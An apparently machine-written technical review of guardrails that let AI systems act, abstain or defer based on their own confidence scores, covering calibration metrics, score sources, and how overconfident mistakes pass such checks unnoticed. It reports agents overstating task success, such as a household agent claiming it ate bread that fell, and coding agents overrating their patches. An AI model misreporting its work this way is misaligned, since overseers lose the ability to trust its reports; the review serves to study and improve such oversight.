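# Guardrails conditioned on a model's own confidence, and how they fail when that confidence is wrong

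## What these guardrails do and what a silent failure is

A guardrail is a check that runs while an AI system is in use and allows an output or action, blocks it or sends it elsewhere. Many guardrails decide based on a confidence score, a number the system produces to estimate how likely its answer or action is to be right or safe. If the score is above a set threshold, the system acts. Otherwise, it either gives no answer and takes no action (abstention) or passes the decision to a person or another system (deferral). Research on classifiers that can withhold a prediction goes back at least to Chow's work of 1970. The idea matters more now that large language models (LLMs, programs trained on huge amounts of text) write code, call software tools and plan for robots, in volumes that nobody can review by hand.

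All of this depends on the score being right. If the system is wrong but its score is above the threshold, the mistake passes the guardrail just as a correct action would. A wrong or harmful action that gets through this way is a silent failure.

### Propose, score, decide

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) shows all three steps clearly. Its agent does household chores in a text-only simulated home. At each step, a small, cheap language model proposes an action, and the system computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities the model gave to the words of that action (high uncertainty means low confidence). If the score is below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, it carries out whatever action a larger, more expensive model proposes. Sending about 15% of decisions to the larger model was enough to match the results of using it throughout.

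The same pattern turns up in several settings:

- In question answering, the model withholds an answer whose confidence falls below the threshold, which is the typical design according to Wen, Yao and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models.
- For agents that use tools, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, put a gate in front of calls such as a refund or a database query, and send the lowest-scoring calls to a person.
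- A robot running KnowNo, a planner described in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), acts only when exactly one of the LLM's candidate actions scores above the threshold, and otherwise asks for help.
- Content filters score a request or a reply for how likely it is to break a policy, and block it if that probability is too high.
- Harm predictors estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, so the confidence score is one minus that estimate.

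Confidence scores can come from word probabilities, the model's own stated estimate or a second model, and designers can set the threshold in several ways. The arithmetic below is the same in every case.

### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

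P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct one and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. A single answer is simply right or wrong, so calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a textbook, points out.

Coverage and selective risk describe the guardrail. Let g(x) be 1 if case x passes and 0 if it does not, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then, following *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017),

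coverage = E[g]

selective risk = E[ℓ · g] / E[g].

Coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if higher confidence scores go with fewer errors.

Calibration is what gives the threshold a meaning. With calibrated scores, the expected error rate among the cases that pass is one minus their mean confidence. Every one of those cases scored at least t, so the rate cannot exceed 1 − t, and a threshold of 95% caps it at 5%. Without calibration the identity becomes

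selective risk = (1 − mean confidence) + (mean confidence − accuracy),

with everything taken over the passed cases. The operator can read the first bracket off the log. The second is the overconfidence, and computing it takes someone who knows which actions were right.

To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins, because almost no two predictions share exactly the same score. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into M equal intervals, put each prediction into the interval that contains its confidence, and compare the share of correct predictions in each bin, acc(Bₘ), with the average confidence there, conf(Bₘ). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many of the n predictions fall in each bin:

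ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

For high-risk uses Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any one bin.

### A calibrated score can be useless

A model that is right 85% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.85 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a guardrail can't use that score to separate right answers from wrong ones. A threshold at or below 0.85 passes every answer, and a higher one defers every answer. The guardrail needs a score that ranks answers, so that right ones tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a constant score like this had a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and an AUROC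 at chance.

In the same simulation, a score that depended only on the question's difficulty and ignored the answer had a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. But for any given question, the score would be the same for a right answer and a wrong one. This is a serious defect in a guardrail, which has to assess each particular action.

A score can also rank cases well but be badly calibrated. If well-ordered scores are compressed into the range from 0.98 to 1, their order doesn't change, but a threshold of 0.95 now lets everything through. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) treats the performance of a thresholded score as a matter of ranking alone. This is fair if the designer can adjust the threshold on labelled data until the results look right, but it isn't enough if they pick 0.95 because they can tolerate 5% errors. Ranking determines which cases go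 to a person, but the designer also needs calibration to predict how many errors to expect among the rest.

Improving calibration can make ranking worse. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average accuracy of its bin, was the best method overall for reducing calibration error, but it lowered the AUROC in most cases. This may be because cases that used to have different scores now share one. Real scores also tend to rank imperfectly even before correction. Piatrashyn and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on 2,411 steps that an LLM judge had labelled right or wrong. The best score had an AUROC of 0.71, so many wrong steps got lower uncertainty scores than right ones.

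### Chance and ignorance

A confidence of 0.5 can mean that the outcome is as random as a coin toss, or that the system lacks the information to predict it. Valdenegro-Toro calls the first case data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. More training data does not remove it, just as repeated measurements of a table with a ruler keep giving slightly different lengths. The second case is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more information. A classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat fails on many cats until it is trained on more of them.

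Deferring to a better-informed person or model can help when the system is uncertain because it lacks knowledge, but not when the outcome is random, like a coin toss. A single score combines both kinds of uncertainty, so the system will defer some cases that the reviewer can't judge any better.

The more serious problem is when the confidence score doesn't reflect the model's lack of knowledge. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a zip code reader processing an envelope with a squashed bug on it. The reader has to divide its probability among the ten digits because "none of the above" is not an option. Valdenegro-Toro shows a real case in which a network trained on handwritten digits was run on pictures of clothing. Even with a method meant to expose model uncertainty, some of the pictures received very low uncertainty.

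### The confident mistake in 1,000 actions

A guardrail of this kind can go wrong by deferring needlessly or by passing a confident mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that underconfident models waste expensive capacity on easy cases, while overconfident ones fail silently on hard ones. Needless deferral is annoying, so people notice it. The person who receives the request sees that the action was fine and can count how often this happens. A confident mistake generates no request, and in the tool-using agents that Zhao and colleagues studied, the action has already run by the time an error surfaces.

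*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) compares two models that are both wrong half the time, one with 95% confidence and the other with 60%, and calls the first more dangerous. For example, a guardrail with a 90% confidence threshold would pass every error from the first model and stop every error from the second.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions to a guardrail with a 95% confidence threshold. The guardrail defers 200 and passes 800, whose mean stated confidence is 97%. If that confidence is accurate, 24 of the 800 (3%) are wrong, but if their true accuracy is 90%, 80 are wrong.

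| | Confidence is right | Confidence is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Actions proposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deferred | 200 | 200 |
| Passed | 800 | 800 |
| Mean stated confidence of passed actions | 97% | 97% |
| True accuracy of passed actions | 97% | 90% |
| Errors that pass | 24 | 80 |

The log holds the first four rows, and they are identical. The 80 errors are also twice the maximum of 40 that a 95% threshold should allow. Reviewing the 200 deferred actions would not help, because it could only reveal needless deferrals. If most of those actions were fine, the operator might well lower the threshold, and more errors would pass.

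This problem does not arise on benchmarks, because their test sets come with answers. Wen and colleagues list metrics for wrong answers and needless abstentions, all of which need a label for every case. Once a system is in use, the labels mostly come from people who happen to notice a mistake. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of user-reported AI agent failures, has 237 cases (3.6%) in which an agent expressed too much certainty. That figure includes only mistakes that somebody caught, so it is probably a poor guide to how common such mistakes are.

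Some tests show gaps much larger than seven points. On the culturally specific questions in *MSQA* (2026), most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence.

### How an average hides a bad top band

A calibration test before deployment may not catch this. In the example, the passed actions make up 80% of the total and their gap is 0.07, so they contribute 0.056 to the ECE. If the deferred actions are perfectly calibrated, the total ECE is also 0.056, which looks like a good result. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) suggests that most calibration researchers would call errors of 0.12 and 0.13 respectable. Yet here an ECE of 0.056 means 56 extra errors in every 1,000 actions, all of them among the passed actions, which nobody reviews.

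The gap is even harder to see in the ECE when few cases pass. Suppose the guardrail passes only the 50 highest-confidence actions in 1,000, with a mean confidence of 98%. Model A is overconfident by 3.8 points in every confidence band. Model B is overconfident by 2 points among the other 950 actions and by 38 points in the top band, where its accuracy is 60%. Both have an ECE of 0.038, but about 3 of the 50 passed actions are wrong for Model A, compared with 20 for Model B. Hiremath and Hiremath similarly argue that an ECE of 0.05 may reflect mild miscalibration everywhere or a small cluster of confident wrong answers.

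Averaging also conceals errors in ways that have nothing to do with the size of the band:

- Opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), scores of 0.35 and 0.65 share a bin in which the true rate is 0.5, and the ECE comes out as zero although both scores are off by 0.15.
- The formula takes absolute values, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reported 80.5% confidence on one group of easier questions and were right 92.0% of the time. For a guardrail that means wasted reviews. The same gap in the other direction would mean errors let through.
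- Pooling different tasks can make a score look calibrated when it is not calibrated on any one of them. The detector of AI misbehaviour in *Just Ask Jev* (2026) had an ECE of 0.047 over all its benchmarks together, and a median of 0.168 within single benchmarks, where perfect calibration would have given 0.074.

Some evidence suggests that language models are worst calibrated when they report high confidence. Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards, to fill in missing parts of 200 formal proofs and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For almost all of them, the gap between confidence and accuracy was largest at the highest confidence levels; GPT-5.2 was the exception. This is one unusual task, and newer models have since come out, but this pattern is the most damaging one for guardrails that rely on a confidence threshold.

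The obvious remedy is to measure calibration only where the guardrail acts. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) does this by computing the calibration error over the accepted cases at each level of coverage. But this requires many labelled cases, because a small sample can make even a perfectly calibrated score look miscalibrated. In simulations from *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the 95th percentile of the ECE for such a score was about 0.05 for a group of 681 cases and 0.20 for a group of 25. With 25 labelled actions in the top band, we would expect about one error at 97% accuracy and two or three at 90%, so the two are hard to tell apart.

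## Where a language model's confidence score comes from and how accurate it is

A guardrail can get a language model's confidence score from five sources: the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, a number it states when asked, the probability it assigns to "true" when asked to check an answer, the agreement among several answers to the same question, and a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Any of these scores can be compared with a threshold, but they measure different things, and a score that works well for one task can be nearly useless for another.

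### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually from among the likeliest. The probability of a whole answer to question x is the product over its n tokens:

P(answer | x) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

This product shrinks as answers get longer. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of 0.98 each give 0.67. Designers therefore often use the average or lowest token probability instead, or perplexity, which is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ) and rises as the tokens become less predictable.

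These scores take almost no extra computation. They measure how predictable the wording was, which is nearly the same as measuring whether it was right when the task is to copy a few characters from a page. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) gives an example in which a model reads a scanned page, and the page's confidence is the lowest token probability in its least certain field. That score had an AUROC of 0.946. For the numeric fields alone, a threshold of 0.99 passed 51.1% of pages with an accuracy of 98.9%.

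When a language model writes code, its token probabilities can be a poor guide to whether the code works. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, ran programs from four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against test suites. On a benchmark of short functions, CodeLlama's average token probability was 0.962 for programs that passed and 0.956 for programs that failed. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks, the average was higher for programs that failed (0.956) than for those that passed (0.943). A guardrail that accepted only the most confident 10% of CodeLlama's BigCodeBench programs would have accepted no working programs.

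In one of their examples, a function should compare every pair of elements in a list, but the faulty version compares only adjacent ones. Each token is as ordinary as in the correct version, and the mistake is in what the program does as a whole. Larger models write far better code than these four, but this kind of mistake doesn't depend on model size.

### A number stated in words

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, from 0 to 100. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose providers hide the token probabilities.

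The model generates the number as text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes it as a confidence c drawn from π(c | x, r, a), where π is the model, x the question, r the model's reasoning and a its answer. The model can also give its confidence before reasoning, and *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the order determines what the number can depend on. Before reasoning, it can depend only on the question, while after answering it can also depend on the reasoning and the answer. The coding agents below show that the later number may not be better.

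A model's stated confidence scores need not follow the rules of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests whether they do with Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5, and exactly one of them will occur, someone who buys both bets at those prices pays $1.10 and gets back $1. The paper also tests whether models follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities as evidence arrives. Models generally broke the rule when they answered without reasoning, but came close to the exact answer when they could reason and run code, even on problems with no closed-form solution.

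A model's stated probability can be very accurate when the model can calculate it. For that, the problem must specify how likely each observation is under each hypothesis, and few of the decisions that guardrails handle do.

### The probability of "true"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced a method that falls between the two above. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then contains the question, the model's answer, and the options (A) True and (B) False. The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token A. It is still a token probability, but the token concerns the answer's correctness instead of its wording. The large models of the time judged their own answers reasonably well with this method, and did better when the prompt first showed several of their own attempts.

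Some of the probability usually goes to tokens other than A and B, so a common variant rescales the score:

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

If a model assigns probability 0.3 to answer A and 0.1 to answer B, the plain score for A is 0.3, but rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 raises it to 0.75. A guardrail with a fixed threshold between those values would treat the same answer differently depending on which score it used.

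### Agreement among repeated samples

If the model is making an answer up, it will often make up a different one next time. Sampling methods use this by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measuring how much the answers vary. The difficulty is that language allows many wordings of one answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues (2024) applied to detecting made-up answers, deals with this by comparing meanings:

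1. Sample several answers to question x.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Add up the probability in each cluster c. If token probabilities are unavailable, use the share of samples in the cluster.
4. Compute the entropy over clusters:

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) · log P(c | x).

Suppose someone asks ten times when a bridge opened. Seven of the answers mean 1932, two mean 1931 and one means 1923. Then

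SE = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.80,

using natural logarithms. Ten answers that all mean 1932 give 0, and ten different years give log 10, or about 2.30. If the ten answers all meant 1932 but used ten different sentences, an entropy over wordings would also come out at 2.30 and suggest total uncertainty.

Low semantic entropy counts as high confidence, so an error that the model repeats in every sample gets the highest possible confidence score. The method also requires generating several answers per question and comparing their meanings, and it works only if correct answers share a meaning. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*. "Regular exercise strengthens muscles" and "Regular exercise reduces stress" can both follow the same instruction perfectly, but they would fall into different clusters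 and raise the entropy.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it works, and predicts whether the answer is right. In the simplest form

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are weights fitted on answers already labelled right or wrong, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The designer needs access to the model's internals and a supply of labelled answers.

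The argument for probes is that a model's activations seem to carry information that never reaches its output. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the activations that tracked accuracy and was well calibrated. The direction that tracked stated confidence was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so the stated confidence was almost unrelated to the accuracy signal.

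For coding agents, *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared token probabilities, recalibrated on labelled data, with a method based on internal representations. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the internal method raised AUROC from 0.510 to 0.704 on Bash tasks and from 0.509 to 0.718 on Python tasks. The Python results for a DeepSeek model give a real example of a calibrated score that is useless to a guardrail. The token score had an ECE of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.520, while the internal method had a worse ECE (0.040) but a better AUROC (0.784).

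### Which score ranks best when the errors are subtle

Heo and colleagues tested most of these methods on the same responses. They used GPT-4 to write responses of similar length that followed an instruction, plainly broke it, or missed it slightly. Four small models (two versions of Llama 2, a Mistral and a Phi-3) then had to tell the good responses from the bad, and the researchers measured the AUROC of each score.

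| Score | Plain errors | Subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 |
| P(True), rescaled | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 |

Probes beat stated confidence for every model when the errors were obvious. They lost that advantage when the errors were subtle, and no method scored above 0.62. Raw sequence probability also did well on responses of natural length, apparently because wrong responses tended to differ in length from correct ones. That difference may not exist on another task.

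These models are old and small, but it still matters that the scores were weakest on subtle errors, because a hurried reviewer would also miss those.

### How often current models are right at 90% confidence

Most measurements from 2026 use stated confidence, because every model can supply it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of particular words in books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.053.

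The study also used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that, despite getting more than half the questions right. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best, erred in the harmless direction, with confidence below its accuracy on all four kinds of question.

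For a guardrail, the figure that counts is the accuracy of the answers above the threshold. Three sources from the autumn of 2026 report it for fairly recent models:

- Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, used 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations and 52 harder case descriptions, each with a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one.
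- *EarthRecord* (2026) had agents answer questions about how land has changed, using four decades of satellite data.
- Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of invented financial documents. The folder held either the relevant documents alone or those documents among many others.

| Model | Task | Share of answers at 0.90 or more | Accuracy of those answers | Source |
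|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Medical examination | 98.8% | 100% | Madrid-García and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medical cases | 44.2% | 100% | Madrid-García and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Satellite data | 54.6% | 97.6% | *EarthRecord* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Satellite data | 1.9% | 100% | *EarthRecord* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Satellite data | 89.1% | 84.9% | *EarthRecord* |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant documents only | 78.9% | 94.8% | Sánchez |
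| Claude Fable 5 | Full folder | 68.6% | 88.9% | Sánchez |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant documents only | 100% | 82.9% | Sánchez |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full folder | 95.9% | 81.4% | Sánchez |

GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence below 0.90 to every answer it got wrong. On the examination, it gave two answers in each language a confidence that low, and one of the two was wrong. On the cases, it got 12 of 52 wrong, and a threshold of 0.90 would have caught all 12 but also deferred 17 right answers. The samples are small (23 right answers out of 23 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 86%), and the examination questions and most of the cases are public, so the model may have trained on them. Even so, these results are evidence that stated confidence can support a guardrail, as is the GPT-6.1 Sol figure on quite different material.

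The same confidence score can correspond to different accuracy in different models. On the satellite questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was underconfident and Gemini 3 Flash was overconfident. A guardrail that sent answers with confidence below 0.90 to a reviewer would have sent 98% of Opus's answers, although even its answers below 0.70 were right 79.0% of the time. The same guardrail would have let through nine in ten of Gemini's answers, and about 15% of those were wrong.

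A single model's confidence can also match its accuracy on one kind of question and be too high on another. On the satellite questions that needed only a calculation from the recorded data, Gemini 3 Flash had a mean confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 91.8%. When the questions needed a map, its accuracy fell to 66.1%, but its mean confidence fell only to 0.91.

On the financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated when it had only the relevant documents, and about five percentage points overconfident when it had to search. The true gaps are probably smaller, because Sánchez found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Confident errors remained under every scoring method Sánchez tried.

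### Agents judging their own work

Answering a question takes one step, but an agent that fixes software or tidies a room takes many and can go wrong at any of them. Its confidence has to cover the whole sequence and, when measured, is considerably less accurate than confidence in a single answer.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model that did the task, then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

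| Model | Mean estimate after the work | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

When Gemini's confidence estimates were close to 100%, about 20% of the patches were correct, so a guardrail that accepted them would have been wrong about 80% of the time.

Estimates made before the work began, from only the task description and existing code, were slightly better at ranking successes above failures for all three models, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.64. For any one model, the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour's explanation is that seeing a plausible patch makes the agent more confident. In one task where the patch failed, the agent that had seen only the problem named the main risk and gave a 45% chance of success, while the agent that saw the patch judged its logic sound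 and gave 82%. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, though, estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, so the ranking did not improve.

Those three models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones have improved unevenly. In *AgentTime* (2026), agents wrote programs and predicted their own scores on hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores, predicting results in the mid-90s for some programs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its scores, typically by more than ten points. Their predecessors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had both overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, but they made their predictions in the same turn as the work, while the newer models made theirs in a separate turn. That difference may partly explain the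 change for Claude.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each attempted 100 household tasks in simulated rooms. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or an object drop without reporting an error, so the model had to notice the problem from the next image. After finishing, each model listed the parts of the task it had completed and gave its confidence in that list. The expected calibration error (ECE) of these final reports ranged from 9.2% to 35.4%, and the models were generally overconfident.

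In one error, a piece of bread fell to the floor before the agent could eat it. Although the bread was in plain view, the agent noticed only that its hand was empty, concluded that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence.

The AUROC was still above chance for every model and every kind of report, from 0.53 to 0.93, so deferring the least confident reports would catch a disproportionate share of errors. Confidence scores also had some value on a much harder task, resolving open conjectures in geometry. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, state a probability for each, and then try to resolve them. Removing faulty entries and problems that were already solved left 87 conjectures.

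| Stated chance | Problems | Mean stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's stated chances of solving the open conjectures add up to about 54 solutions, but it found nine. The ECE was 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, so the scores were still a fair guide to which problems to try first. The set-up differs from a practical guardrail, but it resembles one in that the model kept only the problems it was confident about. Selecting by score tends to favor cases where the score is too high, which probably accounts for some of the gap between expected and actual solutions.

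A model's confidence may be least accurate when the data contain no real effect. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read a data analysis and estimated how often a rerun with slightly different choices would give a more positive conclusion. Its estimates correlated with the actual frequency at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and at 0.18 when they did not.

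### What post-training does to the score

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is lowest on average when the model gives each token a probability equal to its true frequency in that context, so pre-training rewards calibration. In post-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions and produce answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. This goal does not require the probabilities to stay accurate.

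In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's token probabilities on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 after pre-training to 0.074 after post-training. This result became the standard example of post-training damaging calibration, though it covers only one model and one benchmark.

Tuning may not damage every confidence score. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites later work in which models tuned on human feedback gave more reliable confidence in words than in their token probabilities. Tuning can also change the level of confidence separately from how well it ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two code models before and after instruction tuning. Confidence in failing programs rose in both, from 0.869 to 0.922 for OpenCoder. AUROC, which measures how well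 confidence separates working programs from failing ones, stayed at about chance for OpenCoder and rose from 0.44 to 0.57 for DeepSeek-Coder.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way benchmarks award points. Most give 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore expects 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from abstaining, and developers who tune for these benchmarks end up with models that guess. They suggest stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The expected score for answering with probability p of being right is then

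p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. With a target of 0.75, an error costs 3 points, and guessing at 60% loses 0.6 points on average.

This argument about incentives is more about whether a model answers at all than about what confidence score it gives. It does explain why a model can improve on benchmarks without becoming better calibrated. But incentives can't be the full explanation, because GPT-6 Sol also comes from a laboratory that competes on benchmarks, and its confident medical answers were all correct.

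### Training the model to report its true confidence

Developers can also reward the number directly. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when the model reports its true probability, and the Brier score qualifies. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, so the best report is q = p. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) subtracted this penalty from the usual reward for a right answer during reinforcement learning. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, both on the kind of task used in training and on others, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

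Calibration training helps a guardrail by reducing the number of errors with high confidence scores. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after this training, most of a model's errors had low confidence, and the rate of its most confident errors fell by more than a factor of ten. Correct answers also scored somewhat lower, so a guardrail with a fixed threshold would defer more of them.

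How well the gain generalizes is less clear. Some evidence comes from decision models, which choose among fixed options and return a probability for each, without writing text. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maker of one such model, Jev, describes its training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. In the rheumatology tests, Jev's calibration on examination questions was excellent, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.010 in English and 98.5% accuracy on answers to which it gave a probability of 0.90 or more. On the harder cases, the ECE was 0.174, and 11 of the 13 answers at 0.90 or more were right (84.6%).

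Thirteen answers are too few to support a conclusion, but a much larger test showed the same unevenness. *Jev-ToM* (2026) gave Jev 11,117 questions about what people in short stories know and believe. On two of the benchmarks, about 47% of answers passed a confidence threshold of 0.90, but 1.8% of the passed answers were wrong on one benchmark and 34.9% on the other.

Accuracy at high confidence also varies among models of the same type. Across 13 decision models and 1,273 medical questions, Freyer and colleagues found error rates between 1.71% and 12.77% when confidence was 0.90 or more. A model's overall accuracy does not show how accurate it is at high confidence. In *DecisionPivot* (2026), two models were each right on about 70% of items, but when their confidence was 0.90 or more, one was right 93.8% of the time and the other 88.9%.

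An operator who can't retrain a model can recalibrate its score instead, by fitting a curve that turns old scores into better ones. Yang and colleagues used

q̃ = σ(a · logit(q) + b), with a ≥ 0,

where logit(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), and a and b come from labelled reports. On held-out tasks from the same benchmark this lowered the ECE for all eight models. It can't improve the ranking, because the curve never swaps the order of two scores. In the most extreme case, Gemini's judgments about whether its last action had changed anything, recalibration brought the ECE down to 0.03% by moving every score into a single bin, which left little for a threshold to separate.

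Rathnasuriya and Yang got a similar result for code. Recalibration cut CodeLlama's Brier score on one benchmark from 0.459 to 0.248, but always guessing the model's average pass rate would have scored almost exactly the same. They advise against reusing a threshold on another model or kind of task. The same surely applies to a recalibration curve, because it is fitted to the relationship between confidence and accuracy on a particular set of labeled tasks.

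Like the zip code reader, current models have trouble with cases that fit none of the options. Madrid-García and colleagues ran 18 further cases in which none of the listed diagnoses was correct. Six of the nine model set-ups still gave at least one answer a confidence score of 0.90 or more. Adding "None of the above" helped little. GPT-6 Sol never picked that option, although its confident answers had all been right when the correct diagnosis was on the list.

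## How a confidence score becomes a decision to act, abstain or ask

The best place for a guardrail's threshold depends on what errors and deferrals cost.

### A threshold derived from costs

Suppose a proposed action is right with probability p. A wrong action costs E, a deferral costs D, and a right action costs nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) · E, and deferring costs D whatever happens. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) · E < D, or

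p > 1 − D/E.

This is called Chow's rule, after Chow's 1970 work on withholding predictions. If the loss is 100 for an error and 1 for a deferral, the confidence threshold for acting is 0.99.

The rule requires the true probability that an action is right, but the guardrail has only the score. Suppose a wrong action has a loss of 100, deferring has a loss of 1, and an action has a score of 0.995. If the score is right, acting has an expected loss of 0.5, half that of deferring. If the action's true chance of being right is 0.95, the guardrail still allows it, even though the expected loss is 5, five times that of deferring.

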